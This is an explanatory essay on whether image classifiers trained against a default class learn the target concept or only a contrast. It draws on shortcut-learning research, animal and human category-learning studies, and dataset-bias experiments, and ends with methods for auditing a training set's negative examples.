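# Whether image classifiers learn their target concept or only its contrast with a default class

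## What training an image classifier settles and what it leaves open

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list. Researchers have built classifiers to detect pneumonia on X-rays, and online platforms use others to detect nudity or AI-generated pictures. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. Their numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled examples.

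Image classifiers are often trained to separate a target class, such as nudity, tumours or cats, from a default class of other, ordinary images, under a label such as "safe", "real" or "no finding". A network can separate the two almost perfectly and still have learned little about the target, because it can rely on what ordinary images look like or on an incidental difference between the two sets. A moderation filter that has mainly learned what ordinary images look like may block a harmless picture because it is unusual, and a medical classifier that relies on marks particular to one hospital's images may miss disease at another. The accuracy figure that a buyer or regulator sees does not necessarily reveal either fault.

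### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, called the bias. It repeats this with separate weights for each class, giving each class one score, or logit. A deep network first uses many layers to compute features, which are numbers that indicate edges, textures or parts of objects. Its last layer then computes the same kind of weighted sum from these features.

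A score can be any number, including a negative one. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The highest score always gets the highest probability. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the example of a picture with scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives 21% cat, 69% chicken and 10% dog.

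Training also needs a measure of error, usually cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. An optimiser then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, one batch of images at a time. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent.

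The gradient of the loss with respect to each class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. For the chicken picture, the three gradients are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. The optimiser steps in the opposite direction, so the chicken score rises and the other two fall. The gradients sum to zero for every image, which *The Z-loss* (2016) interprets as competition between the classes.

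### With two classes, only the difference counts

Let *t* be the score for the target and *d* the score for the default class. Softmax then reduces to

p(target) = exp(t) / (exp(t) + exp(d)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − d))).

The probability depends on the target score t and the default score d only through their difference, t − d. Scores of 3 and 1 give the target a probability of 88%, as do 103 and 101, and −1 and −3. The classifier is equally confident with the last pair, even though two negative scores might suggest that the picture resembles neither class. The loss depends only on this probability, so it is the same for all three pairs and provides no basis for favouring one during training.

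In the two-class model, adding the same vector to both classes' weights leaves every prediction unchanged, as the University of Edinburgh lecture notes *Softmax regression* point out. An exercise in *Dive into Deep Learning* adds that gradient descent never changes the sum of the two weight vectors. This follows from the zero sum above, since each update to one class's weights is the exact opposite of the update to the other's. If both weight vectors start at zero, they remain opposites throughout training. A green patch that counts towards "dog" then counts equally against "cat", and the model has no separate place to build up a description of cats.

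Adding the same constant to all of an image's class scores does not change the classifier's predictions, even if the constant differs from image to image, so ordinary training does not constrain the overall level of the scores. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) adds a term to the loss that trains this level to be high for images like those in the training data and low for others. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network reached 92.9% accuracy, against 93.6% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The network evidently had room for some description of the images themselves, which ordinary training does not require.

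*Binary Classification from Positive-Confidence Data* (Ishida, Niu and Sugiyama, 2017) distinguishes methods that aim at "describing" one class from those that aim at "discriminating" between two. Cross-entropy training is a discriminating method. A network trained this way can still learn what cats look like, and probably will if that is the easiest way to separate the two classes, but the loss doesn't require it.

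### Cat or dog, cat or anything else, and a thousand classes

Classifiers come in three common set-ups, and the argument applies to each a little differently.

With two named classes, such as cat and dog, every training picture shows one or the other. Neither label fits a picture of a monkey, and nobody has specified what the network should do with one.

A classifier trained to separate cats from everything else, with a large mixed collection of pictures without cats as its default class, still learns a single difference. That difference is between the cat pictures and whichever pictures somebody collected to stand for the rest (the negative set), which can have accidental patterns of its own. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) observes that many such networks have just one output, for the positive class. That output shouldn't be treated as a measure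 of how cat-like a picture is, because it is still a contrast between the two classes. The University of Edinburgh notes show that a single-output model is the two-class model with one class's weights fixed at zero.

A classifier with many classes has to separate each class from all the others, which narrows the features it can rely on. Grass may separate dogs from indoor cats, but it won't separate dogs from sheep. Still, softmax ignores anything that all the scores have in common, and even a thousand classes leave a network free to disregard much of what an image shows. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) took a network trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and constructed images that showed the content of one picture but received exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as another. They attributed this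 largely to cross-entropy, which gives "no incentive to explain all class-dependent aspects of the input". Images made this way are far from anything a camera produces, so the experiment shows how much a network can ignore, but is weaker evidence of how often that matters on ordinary photographs.

### Why a held-out test set shares the training set's accidents

Developers usually check a classifier on a held-out test set. They shuffle the labelled images, set some aside, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the ones they set aside. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training images.

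Testing a network on a randomly held-out part of an image collection can't reveal whether it relies on a coincidental pattern that runs through the whole collection. If nearly every dog in the collection stands on grass, the same will be true in both the training and test parts, and a network that detects grass will pass the test. Images drawn from the same source in the same way as the training data are in-distribution. An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a dog on a beach or, for a classifier trained on one hospital's images, an image from another hospital's scanner.

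Networks can get a surprising amount out of such accidents. The 2021 conference paper *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* describes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 images with 95% of the pixels missing, and on ImageNet images with 90% missing. They lost very little test accuracy. Whatever signal remained in those pixels was in both the training and test images, so a high score on either benchmark is weak evidence that a network has recognised an object.

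### Shortcut learning: stars and moons

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcut learning. In that account, a network has learned a shortcut when its rule does well on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution tests that the intended rule would pass.

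One demonstration used 4,000 training images, each with a single white shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Half showed a star, always in the top right or bottom left quarter. The other half showed a moon, always in the top left or bottom right. A network of three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the entire layer before it, learned to classify all the training images correctly. On 2,000 new images where the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy dropped to 51.0%, about what guessing would give. The network had learned to classify the images by the shape's location rather than its form.

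Position and shape both solve the task the network received, so learning position is not a mistake in training. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, the same researchers' plain-language version of the paper, says there is no reason to expect a network to prefer one over the other. People expect shape because they already know what "star" and "moon" mean, and the training data don't contain that knowledge.

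A second network in the same experiment got 100% on both sets. It was a convolutional network, which passes the same small filters over the whole picture, and it then averaged the results over all positions, which removed information about location before the final scores. It may still not have learned shape, because the moons were smaller than the stars, and Geirhos and colleagues note that counting white pixels also solves the task. Moving the shapes doesn't change that count, so only a test with shapes of varying size would expose this shortcut. In general, each test of this kind rules out only the shortcut that it breaks.

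Classifiers trained on photographs can also rely on features that merely correlate with the target. In examples that Geirhos and colleagues collected, networks failed to recognise cows on a beach, and one captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and much worse elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that because pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others.

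*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more formal definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it carries none once the system is in use. Strictly applied, this definition would exclude the stars and moons example, because shape alone determines the label and position adds no information. The looser definition is more useful for image classifiers, because the worrying case is often one like this, where the target is plainly visible in every training picture but the network uses something else.

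Classifiers often learn the shortcut even when both solutions are available, partly because of how the loss behaves. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that once a network uses the shortcut to fit most of the training images confidently, the loss on those images flattens out and leaves little signal for learning anything further. On Waterbirds, a benchmark in which land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water, the paper's ordinary classifier scored 88.8% overall and 32.2% on its worst combination of bird and background.

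LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved something similar for a small two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The true label in their model depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input predicts it alone, while a third input, the shortcut, matches the label almost every time. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and this then hinders it from learning the true rule. The final network is right on nearly all examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and wrong on nearly all where it disagrees. The proof assumes that the share of disagreeing examples shrinks toward zero as the problem grows. When that share is fixed, early evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule, though it keeps the shortcut as well. Whether the network learns the true rule therefore seems to depend heavily on how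 common counterexamples are in the training set. The result may not carry over to photograph classifiers, because it concerns a two-layer network trained on artificial inputs.

### A photograph of grass

On the forum of fast.ai, which runs a popular online course in deep learning, a beginner started a thread called *First classifier* after trying a cat-or-dog classifier on pictures of other things. The classifier's probability for "cat" was 1 for a cat, 0.000015 for a dog, 0.011 for a house and 0.991 for a monkey. It therefore gave about 99% probability to "dog" for the house and to "cat" for the monkey, though neither label applied to either picture. Converted back into score differences (cat minus dog), the probabilities are roughly −11.1 for the dog, −4.5 for the house and +4.7 for the monkey.

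Another user replied with a favourite example from a similar classifier, which had labelled a photograph of plain grass "dog" with some confidence. The user attributed this to grass appearing only in the training pictures of dogs. This is a poor out-of-distribution test by the standards of Geirhos and colleagues, who want a test image to have a well-defined right answer, which grass lacks. It is also an anecdote, and nobody in the thread checked the explanation. The picture could still help show what the network responds to.

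The user may well have been right, in which case grass had become evidence for "dog". But a network that had learned to recognise cats and very little else would have given the same output, because grass contains no cat and "dog" is the only other answer. Neither the training loss nor a test set of cats and dogs can distinguish these two networks. A photograph of an empty car park might. The network that recognises only cats should label it "dog" too, while there is no particular reason to expect that label from a network that relies on grass.

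## What would count as having learned the target

A small example with invented numbers shows what different classifiers should output for a picture with evidence for neither class, like the empty car park. It is best to work this out before testing, because almost any result looks reasonable once someone starts to explain it.

### Three classifiers with equal loss

Suppose the "safe" images used to train a nudity filter all happen to show clothed people. The filter's last layer receives two features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The target feature, *t*, is a naked body, and the default feature, *d*, is clothing. (These letters stood for class scores in the softmax formula, but from here on they stand for evidence in the picture.) Every training image has exactly one of the two features.

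At least three formulas for the score difference, target minus default, solve this task. A target detector, 8t − 4, answers "target" when it finds target evidence and "default" otherwise. A default detector, 4 − 8d, answers "default" when it finds evidence of the default images and "target" otherwise. A two-sided classifier, 4t − 4d, weighs one kind of evidence against the other. Softmax turns their scores into these probabilities of "target":

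| Image | t | d | Target detector (8t − 4) | Default detector (4 − 8d) | Two-sided classifier (4t − 4d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image of the target | 1 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Training image of the default class | 0 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Image with neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.5 |
| Image with both features | 1 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.5 |

All three have a loss of 0.018 on every training image and would get identical results on a held-out test set from the same collection. They differ only in the last two rows.

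A landscape has neither feature. The target detector passes it as safe, the default detector blocks it with 98% confidence, and the two-sided classifier scores the two classes about equally, so a minor detail would determine its output. A classifier's fallback output is the one it gives when an image contains none of the evidence it learned to use, and for the default detector that output is "target". A picture of a naked person standing beside a clothed one has both features, and the default detector makes the opposite mistake by passing it as safe.

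The last two rows are predictions for tests on real classifiers, as long as the test image isn't so strange that the features stop working. Real features are graded, so results will usually fall between the columns.

### Which solution has the smallest weights

The three formulas belong to one family. Any score of the form

(4 − c)t − (4 + c)d + c

equals 4 on the target images and −4 on the default images, whatever the value of c. The constant c is the bias, and it is also the score of an image with neither feature. An image with both gets −c. Setting c to −4, 4 and 0 gives the target detector, the default detector and the two-sided classifier.

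The squares of the two feature weights add up to 32 + 2c², which is 32 for the two-sided classifier and 64 for each of the others. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that developers often add to the loss, therefore favors the two-sided classifier. Plain gradient descent also produces it in this example if all weights start at zero. Each target image raises the weight on *t* and the bias, while each default image lowers the weight on *d* and the bias. With equal numbers of both, the changes to the bias cancel and c stays at zero. Training is therefore likely to produce the two-sided classifier when the two features are equally prominent.

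Features are rarely equally prominent, though. If clothing produces a value of 3 instead of 1, the smallest feature weights that keep the training scores at 4 and −4 are 0.8 for *t* and −2.4 for *d*, with a bias of 3.2. A landscape then gets a 96% probability of nudity, so the classifier is close to a default detector. If the naked body produces the value of 3 and clothing produces 1, the landscape gets 4%. The classifier relies mostly on the more prominent feature, whichever class it belongs to.

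This arithmetic applies only to a last layer that receives ready-made features. A deep network also learns the features, and we can't predict from the example how strong each will become. But the example does give a reason not to assume that a filter detects only the target just because its developers wanted it to.

### When the target evidence is itself a shortcut

Feature *t* marks the target in the training images, but it may not be the target itself. If *t* is a large area of bare skin, the classifier will still match the target detector's column on landscapes and mixed pictures, but it will also block pictures of sumo wrestlers and babies in nappies. The table can show which class the evidence comes from, but a separate test is needed to establish whether that evidence is the right concept.

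Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested whether networks had learned the concepts they predicted. The networks were the first stage of concept bottleneck models, which predict named attributes of an image, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and then use them to choose a class. When the researchers removed the bill from one photograph of a bird, the network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. When they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of the three with high confidence.

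Three proposed checks go beyond ordinary test accuracy. The first removes the concept from the image and counts how often the prediction changes from present to absent. The second compares accuracy on images where two correlated concepts are both present or both absent with accuracy on images that show only one of them. The third, called the pointing game, uses a heat map of the pixels that seem to have influenced the output and checks whether its hottest point lies on the object. Heidemann and colleagues advise caution with the pointing game because such maps are known to be unreliable.

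Computer-generated scenes allow exact control of the correlation. When a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) always appeared together in training, the network was right about the torus in 99.5% of scenes from an uncorrelated test set, but about the icosphere in only 43.1%. It had learned the torus and used it as a proxy for the icosphere. With cubes and spheres, accuracy fell for both, to 66.1% and 78.4%. In a milder case, with a correlation of 0.89 and half the training data, all three checks showed a problem with the icosphere that did not appear in ordinary test accuracy.

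The checks can disagree on photographs. For the numbers 1 and 2 on German traffic signs, the accuracy comparison suggested that the networks had learned 1 properly and had trouble with 2. But removing the 1 from a sign barely affected either prediction, while removing the 2 changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other correlated features played a role. The sample of edited images was small and the networks varied a lot, but the disagreement is a good reason not to certify a classifier on one check.

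In the nudity example, the correlation between *t* and *d* is −1, so a tester can use images with both features or neither to check whether the classifier uses *d*. To find out whether *t* is nudity or just skin, the tester also needs images that separate nudity from skin.

### The case for contrast

There is a good argument that a better negative set would be enough. A filter's job is to sort images, so if it sorts all of them correctly, there is little reason to require more. The three classifiers tie only because the negative set is poor. If landscapes labelled "safe" are added, the loss on each is 0.018 for the target detector, 0.69 for the two-sided classifier and 4.02 for the default detector. This breaks the tie, and training will move towards the target detector. Adding images of babies and wrestlers labelled "safe" would similarly raise the loss for a classifier that uses the skin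 shortcut.

Research on animals gives this view some support. Pigeons can learn to peck only at photographs that contain people, and *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* reports that they can also learn harder tasks, such as telling benign from malignant breast tissue. In the 1970s, Richard Herrnstein and co-workers found that pigeons could sort pictures with trees from pictures without them, even when the latter included near misses such as celery and a vine climbing a wall. D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, trained seven monkeys on slides with and without people and found that, after 20 to 100 examples, they could sort new slides at first sight. According to *Mechanisms of object recognition*, pigeons that train on more examples learn more slowly but do better on new images.

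The weak point of the argument from contrast is the quality of the negatives. In *Categorical Discrimination and Generalization in Pigeons*, Astley and Wasserman rewarded pigeons for responding to certain slides and not to others, and the birds made the most errors on unrewarded slides from the same category as the rewarded ones. For a filter, the equivalent is a safe picture that closely resembles the target, and adding more landscapes to the negatives does not teach that distinction. Nor can anybody collect every kind of ordinary picture. The argument is right about what an ideal negative set would achieve, but a developer with a real one still has to find out which solutions it failed to rule out.

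### Why two-choice tasks are weak evidence

Sorting new pictures correctly does not show what an animal learned. In D'Amato and Van Sant's experiments, the colour red seems to have determined some of the monkeys' choices, which would make it a shortcut tied to the target class, like bare skin. D'Amato and Van Sant conceded that their experiments could not show whether the monkeys used a concept or responded to visual similarity.

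Jensen and Altschul (2015), in *Two Perils of Binary Categorization*, argue that two-choice tasks are the weakest possible evidence for concepts. With only two categories in training, a learner "need only identify some difference that distinguishes them, and nothing more". They demonstrated this with a simple image classifier that sorts pictures by small local features and has no capacity for abstraction. They trained it on two categories from a standard photograph collection, then on three, and so on up to ten. One of these was "background", a mixture of scenes with no common object. With three categories, the classifier labelled 90% of background pictures correctly, which Jensen and Altschul attribute to elimination. This figure fell steadily as they added categories.

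They also worry about guessing. They retrained the classifier on 102 categories and had it match two pictures to two labels. It still scored 72% on its ten worst categories, which would be considered high in many animal studies.

The guessing problem hardly affects the classifiers discussed here. With two equally common classes, random guesses are right half the time, so 98% accuracy leaves room for guessing on at most 4% of images. The narrow-contrast problem does apply to them, but the background result can be interpreted more favourably for a filter than for an animal study. A classifier that recognises aeroplanes and motorbikes, and labels everything else "background", defaults to the output a moderator would want. Mixed background scenes have little in common to learn, so the classifier is pushed to learn the features of the other classes. A uniform default class, like the clothed people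 in the example, removes that pressure.

Animal psychologists also have a test for nearly the same distinction as that between the three classifiers. An animal that reliably picks the rewarded one of two stimuli may have learned to select the right one, to reject the wrong one, or both. Wolff, Galizio and Bruce (2024), in *This or not that*, separated these possibilities in four rats that lifted scented lids for food. They used a "blank" odour that was the wrong choice next to a rewarded odour and the right choice next to an unrewarded one. A rat that only selects will do well on the first kind of trial but have no basis for choosing on the second, and a rat that only rejects will show the reverse.

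All four rats scored above chance on both kinds of trial, so they were two-sided, but at least one was unevenly so, scoring only just over 60% when it had to reject. The comparison with image classifiers is limited. The rats had already had 18 to 41 sessions of practice in which the blank's meaning depended on its partner, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what ordinary two-choice training produces. The rats also compared two lids, whereas an image classifier judges a single picture.

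### How much to ask of a concept

Some philosophers would require much more than a robust ability to sort. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. A person can learn to pick distributors out of a pile of engine parts by their shape without knowing what a distributor is. Someone who knows what a distributor does can also accept one with an odd shape and reject a lookalike. Allen and Hauser hold that Herrnstein's pigeons demonstrated only the first kind of recognition.

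Allen's *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999) proposes that it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if it can tell some Xs from some non-Xs, can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and gets better as a result. These criteria are testable, and Allen offers them as good grounds for attributing a concept, not as a definition.

An ordinary image classifier fails this test at the second step, because its weights are fixed once training ends and no part of it checks its answers. All three classifiers in the table fail in the same way, so the criterion doesn't help in choosing between them. Allen and Hauser's distinction is more useful, at least for some targets. A filter for nakedness can do well on appearance alone because nakedness is visible, but whether a picture is pornography depends partly on what it is for. A medical illustration may look like pornography without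 being pornography, just as an object can be shaped like a distributor without being one.

### Does the training question matter?

*The effect of training methodology on knowledge representation in categorization* (Hélie, Shamloo and Ell, 2017) compared two ways of training people to categorize striped discs. The 61 participants saw discs from four categories that differed in the tilt of the stripes. One group answered "A or B?" and "C or D?". The other group saw the same discs but answered "Is this an A?" and so on, with the wrong discs still drawn from the paired category. Both groups learned equally well. Both groups then had to tell B from C, a new contrast, without feedback. Accuracy fell by about 20 points to 56.3% in the A-or-B group, and by 5.5 points to 70.9% in the yes-or-no group.

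The researchers' explanation is that the A-or-B group mostly learned where the boundary between two categories lies, while the yes-or-no group learned more about each category. Using statistical models, they classed 40% of the A-or-B group and 68% of the yes-or-no group as having learned about the categories themselves. They point out that knowing only what separates cats from dogs may not help someone tell a cat from a ferret.

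The effect vanished in a second experiment with 59 people, where the categories depended on tilt and stripe width together. In that experiment, most people in both groups learned about the categories. Hélie and colleagues also note that most of the people they classed as boundary learners had done badly in training, so some may have learned little.

The difference between the two questions also has no counterpart in an image classifier. Renaming the default class from "clothed" to "not nude" changes no pixel or label, so the gradients stay the same. The content of the class, however, can change. *Priming for Performance* describes what psychologists call A/not-A tasks, in which the members of A are variations on one prototype and there is no second prototype to learn, whereas A/B tasks have two. The two tasks appear to rely on different memory systems in people. The A/not-A design is useful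 for a classifier because a default class without a common pattern gives a detector of that class little to detect.

A different approach is to have people predict features instead of labels. The learner sees the category name and an incomplete example, then fills in the missing feature. Several psychologists have argued that this teaches what members of a category are like, while ordinary classification teaches only the differences between categories. Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, dispute this. Their participants learned pairs of artificial categories by one method or the other, and mostly reported using rules under both. Seeing the category name affected which rules they tried, but the evidence did not support two kinds of representation. The items varied in only three features with two values each, so the result may not extend to cats or tumours.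 Another limitation is that the 120 students in the first experiment, who learned about alien rocket ships, did fairly poorly on all but the simplest categories.

*Cognition of relational discovery* reports that people who learned by filling in features did better when they had to apply their knowledge to quite different material, but worse in training and on test items similar to it. This matters for anyone who picks classifiers by test score, because on the equivalent of a held-out test set these people would have looked like the poorer learners.

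### A standard for filters

A sensible standard for a filter lies between test accuracy and Allen's criteria. By this standard, a classifier has learned the target to the extent that adding the target to a picture raises the classifier's score and removing it lowers the score, whatever else is in the picture. In the worked example, adding a naked body raises the target detector's score by 8 and the two-sided classifier's score by 4, but doesn't change the default detector's score. These results are the same whether or not the picture also contains clothing.

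Learning the target is therefore a matter of degree. The test also has to change the target itself, since adding only bare skin would measure the shortcut. A classifier can use the target and still make the wrong decision. If the two-sided filter blocks pictures above a probability of 0.8, it will pass the picture of a naked person beside a clothed one, which scores 0.5, even though the naked body raised the score as much as it would in any other picture.

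## Checking the training set for what the default images share

A network can learn a shortcut only if something besides the target separates the two classes in its training images. For example, if every default image came from one website and every target image from another, any trace that either site leaves on its pictures will also separate the classes. A tester can look for such differences without having the classifier. This is a good first step because the differences also suggest which test images to try later.

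### An inventory of the two classes

The tester makes one list for the target images and another for the negative set, and compares them line by line. Each list should cover:

- source: which websites, hospitals or older collections the pictures came from, who chose them, and by what search or rule
- format: file type, compression, original size, and any cropping or resizing
- setting: places, backgrounds, lighting and camera angle
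- subject: the people and objects in the pictures, including details that have nothing to do with the label, such as age or clothing.

Every line that differs between the lists is a possible shortcut. For the hypothetical nudity filter in the previous section, the lists would show that all the "safe" pictures contain clothed people and that neither class contains a landscape, the kind of picture on which the three example classifiers disagreed.

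Looking through a few hundred images from each class reveals many of the features they share, and software can help with larger collections. *ConceptScope* (2025) presents a tool that identifies the backgrounds, objects and events that recur in a class's images. For example, it showed that in large public collections, balance beams appear mostly at gymnastics competitions and certain dog breeds often appear at dog shows.

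Differences in source deserve the most attention because images from different sources also differ in many other ways. They are also very common. In training sets for detectors of AI-generated images, for instance, the real and generated images nearly always come from different sources.

### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, showed how recognisable an image's source can be. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections used in object recognition research and trained simple linear classifiers to name the collection each image came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. Most of the collections' creators had aimed for as much variety as possible, so the task should have been very hard. The best classifier reached 39% accuracy on new images, compared with 8% for guessing.

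The classifier could tell the collections apart partly because they had different subjects. Some had more city scenes and others more countryside, and some contained professional photographs and others amateur snapshots. To reduce the effect of subject, Torralba and Efros repeated the experiment with only cars, cropped from the images of five collections. The classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection showed its cars mainly from the side, another had many racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car.

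When a developer takes the target images from one collection and the default images from another, an image's collection determines its class. A network can then get a high test score by recognizing which collection each image came from.

### Negative set bias

The same paper introduced the term negative set bias. A dataset defines "car" partly through its pictures without cars. If those pictures don't represent the full range of things that aren't cars, a classifier trained on them may be confidently wrong about what they leave out.

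To measure this, Torralba and Efros trained car detectors and person detectors on each of six collections, using 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples per detector. They tested each detector twice on positives from its own collection, once against negatives from that collection and once against the same number of negatives drawn from all six. The scores below are average precision, which is 100 when a detector ranks every true example above every negative.

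| Collection | Car, own negatives | Car, pooled negatives | Person, own negatives | Person, pooled negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

For SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, the scores fell by roughly 15 to 22%. Torralba and Efros infer that the detectors confused some of the unfamiliar negatives with the target. ImageNet's scores did not fall, which they attribute to its very varied negatives. The scores for Caltech-101 and MSRC fell little or not at all, but this is probably because their images are too easy, so their results are weak evidence about the quality of their negatives.

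The positives were the same in both tests, so the fall must come from negatives that scored too high, but the test doesn't show why they did. A default detector would give a high score to anything unlike its own negatives, while a detector that had learned roads instead of cars would give a high score to an empty street. Still, the test is easy to run because it needs only negatives that other people have already collected.

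Torralba and Efros also ask whether a negative set can be representative and still be too small. Nearly every photograph of a boat shows water, so a classifier can find boats by finding water. They argue that a large negative set that includes rivers, lakes and seas without boats would "push" the classifier towards the boat itself. They did not test this, since a proper test would take a huge amount of labelled data. The argument is still convincing, for the same reason that pictures of babies and wrestlers would help the nudity filter. A random sample of the world's photographs may contain too few pictures of water without boats to have this effect, so a developer may have to add them on purpose.

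The detectors of 2011 used hand-designed features. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) tested for the same problem with features from a neural network trained on ImageNet. One classifier learned to find cows in the MSRCORID collection and scored 97.7 there. It scored 14.1 on PASCAL's cows and PASCAL's negatives, but 69.4 on PASCAL's cows and MSRCORID's negatives.

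Tommasi and colleagues conclude that negative set bias persists whatever features a classifier uses. The jump from 14.1 to 69.4 is also what one would expect from a default detector. Such a detector would give high scores to both a PASCAL cow and a PASCAL bus, because both look unlike MSRCORID's negatives. The effect did not appear in every collection. A classifier trained on the cows of ETH80, a laboratory collection, did badly on other collections' cows with either set of negatives.

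### The same game with modern networks

Collections have grown from thousands of images to billions since 2011, with much of the growth coming from automatic collection on the web. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three of these collections: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. They trained an ordinary modern network on a million images from each, and it classified new images by source with 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible sets of three drawn from six collections.

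People are much worse than networks at this. Twenty machine-learning researchers, with unlimited time to browse the labelled training images, averaged 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 weights, far fewer than usual, reached 72.4%. So a tester who looks through both classes and sees no difference can't conclude that there isn't one.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, set out to find what the networks were using. They reduced all the images to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on the result:

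| What remained of each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of which object type is where | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by another model | 63.8% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

Almost everything about the images carried some information about their source, even a single average colour, because YFCC's photographs are darker than the others.

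Researchers disagree about which of these differences matters most. Liu and He trained and tested networks on images they had blurred, recoloured, shrunk or covered in noise, and accuracy mostly stayed above 75%. They took this as evidence that the networks used more than invisible technical traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that those changes left the most important trace in place. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them all to the size a network requires leaves subtle patterns that depend on the original size.

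The paper's best evidence comes from computer-generated textures with no content. Three trained networks assigned 75 to 83% of 1,000 textures to DataComp when the textures were 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, about half went to CC. Networks trained only on the residue of resizing (the difference between an image and a copy shrunk to the standard size and enlarged again) scored 88 to 89%, slightly better than networks trained on the images themselves.

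Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three groups by content, without using the source labels. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, and they conclude that the collections differ little in content. That conclusion seems too strong. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, captions alone were enough to identify an image's collection with nearly 64% accuracy. Sorting without labels can also miss real differences. In one of Saleknia and Sabokrou's own checks, it separated original images from artificially sharpened copies with 50.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, while a simple classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 76.6%.

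The result with labels is the relevant one for checking a training set, because a filter is also trained with labels and can exploit any difference they expose. All three papers support the same practice on this point. Saleknia and Sabokrou compare removing technical traces to whack-a-mole, because when one trace is removed, the network starts using another.

### Training a classifier on the differences alone

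Experiments like those of Zeng and colleagues show how to measure the candidate differences from the inventory. For each difference, the tester makes a version of the training set that contains that difference and, as far as possible, nothing of the target. This version can be a spreadsheet of widths, heights and file sizes for file properties, three numbers per image for colour, or the pictures with the target covered up for setting. The tester then trains a small classifier to separate target from default using only this version.

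Suppose a nudity filter scores 97% on its test set, and a classifier given only each picture's width and height scores 95%. The filter may have learned a great deal about nudity, but its 97% is hardly evidence of that. If the second classifier had scored close to 50%, with the same number of pictures in each class, that would rule out only width and height as an explanation for the filter's score.

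To help catch mistakes in the procedure, the tester can run a control by splitting one class at random into two halves and training the same small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier should do no better than chance on new images. Liu and He ran this kind of control with three random samples from YFCC and got about 33% accuracy, which is chance for three groups, even when the network had memorised its training images perfectly.

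A quick version of the check uses only a corner of each picture. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a comparison of object-recognition datasets in which classifiers received only a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each image and still scored well above chance. The effect was stronger in datasets that researchers had photographed under controlled conditions than in those made of web photographs, such as ImageNet, perhaps because a studio's lighting and camera leave a more consistent trace.

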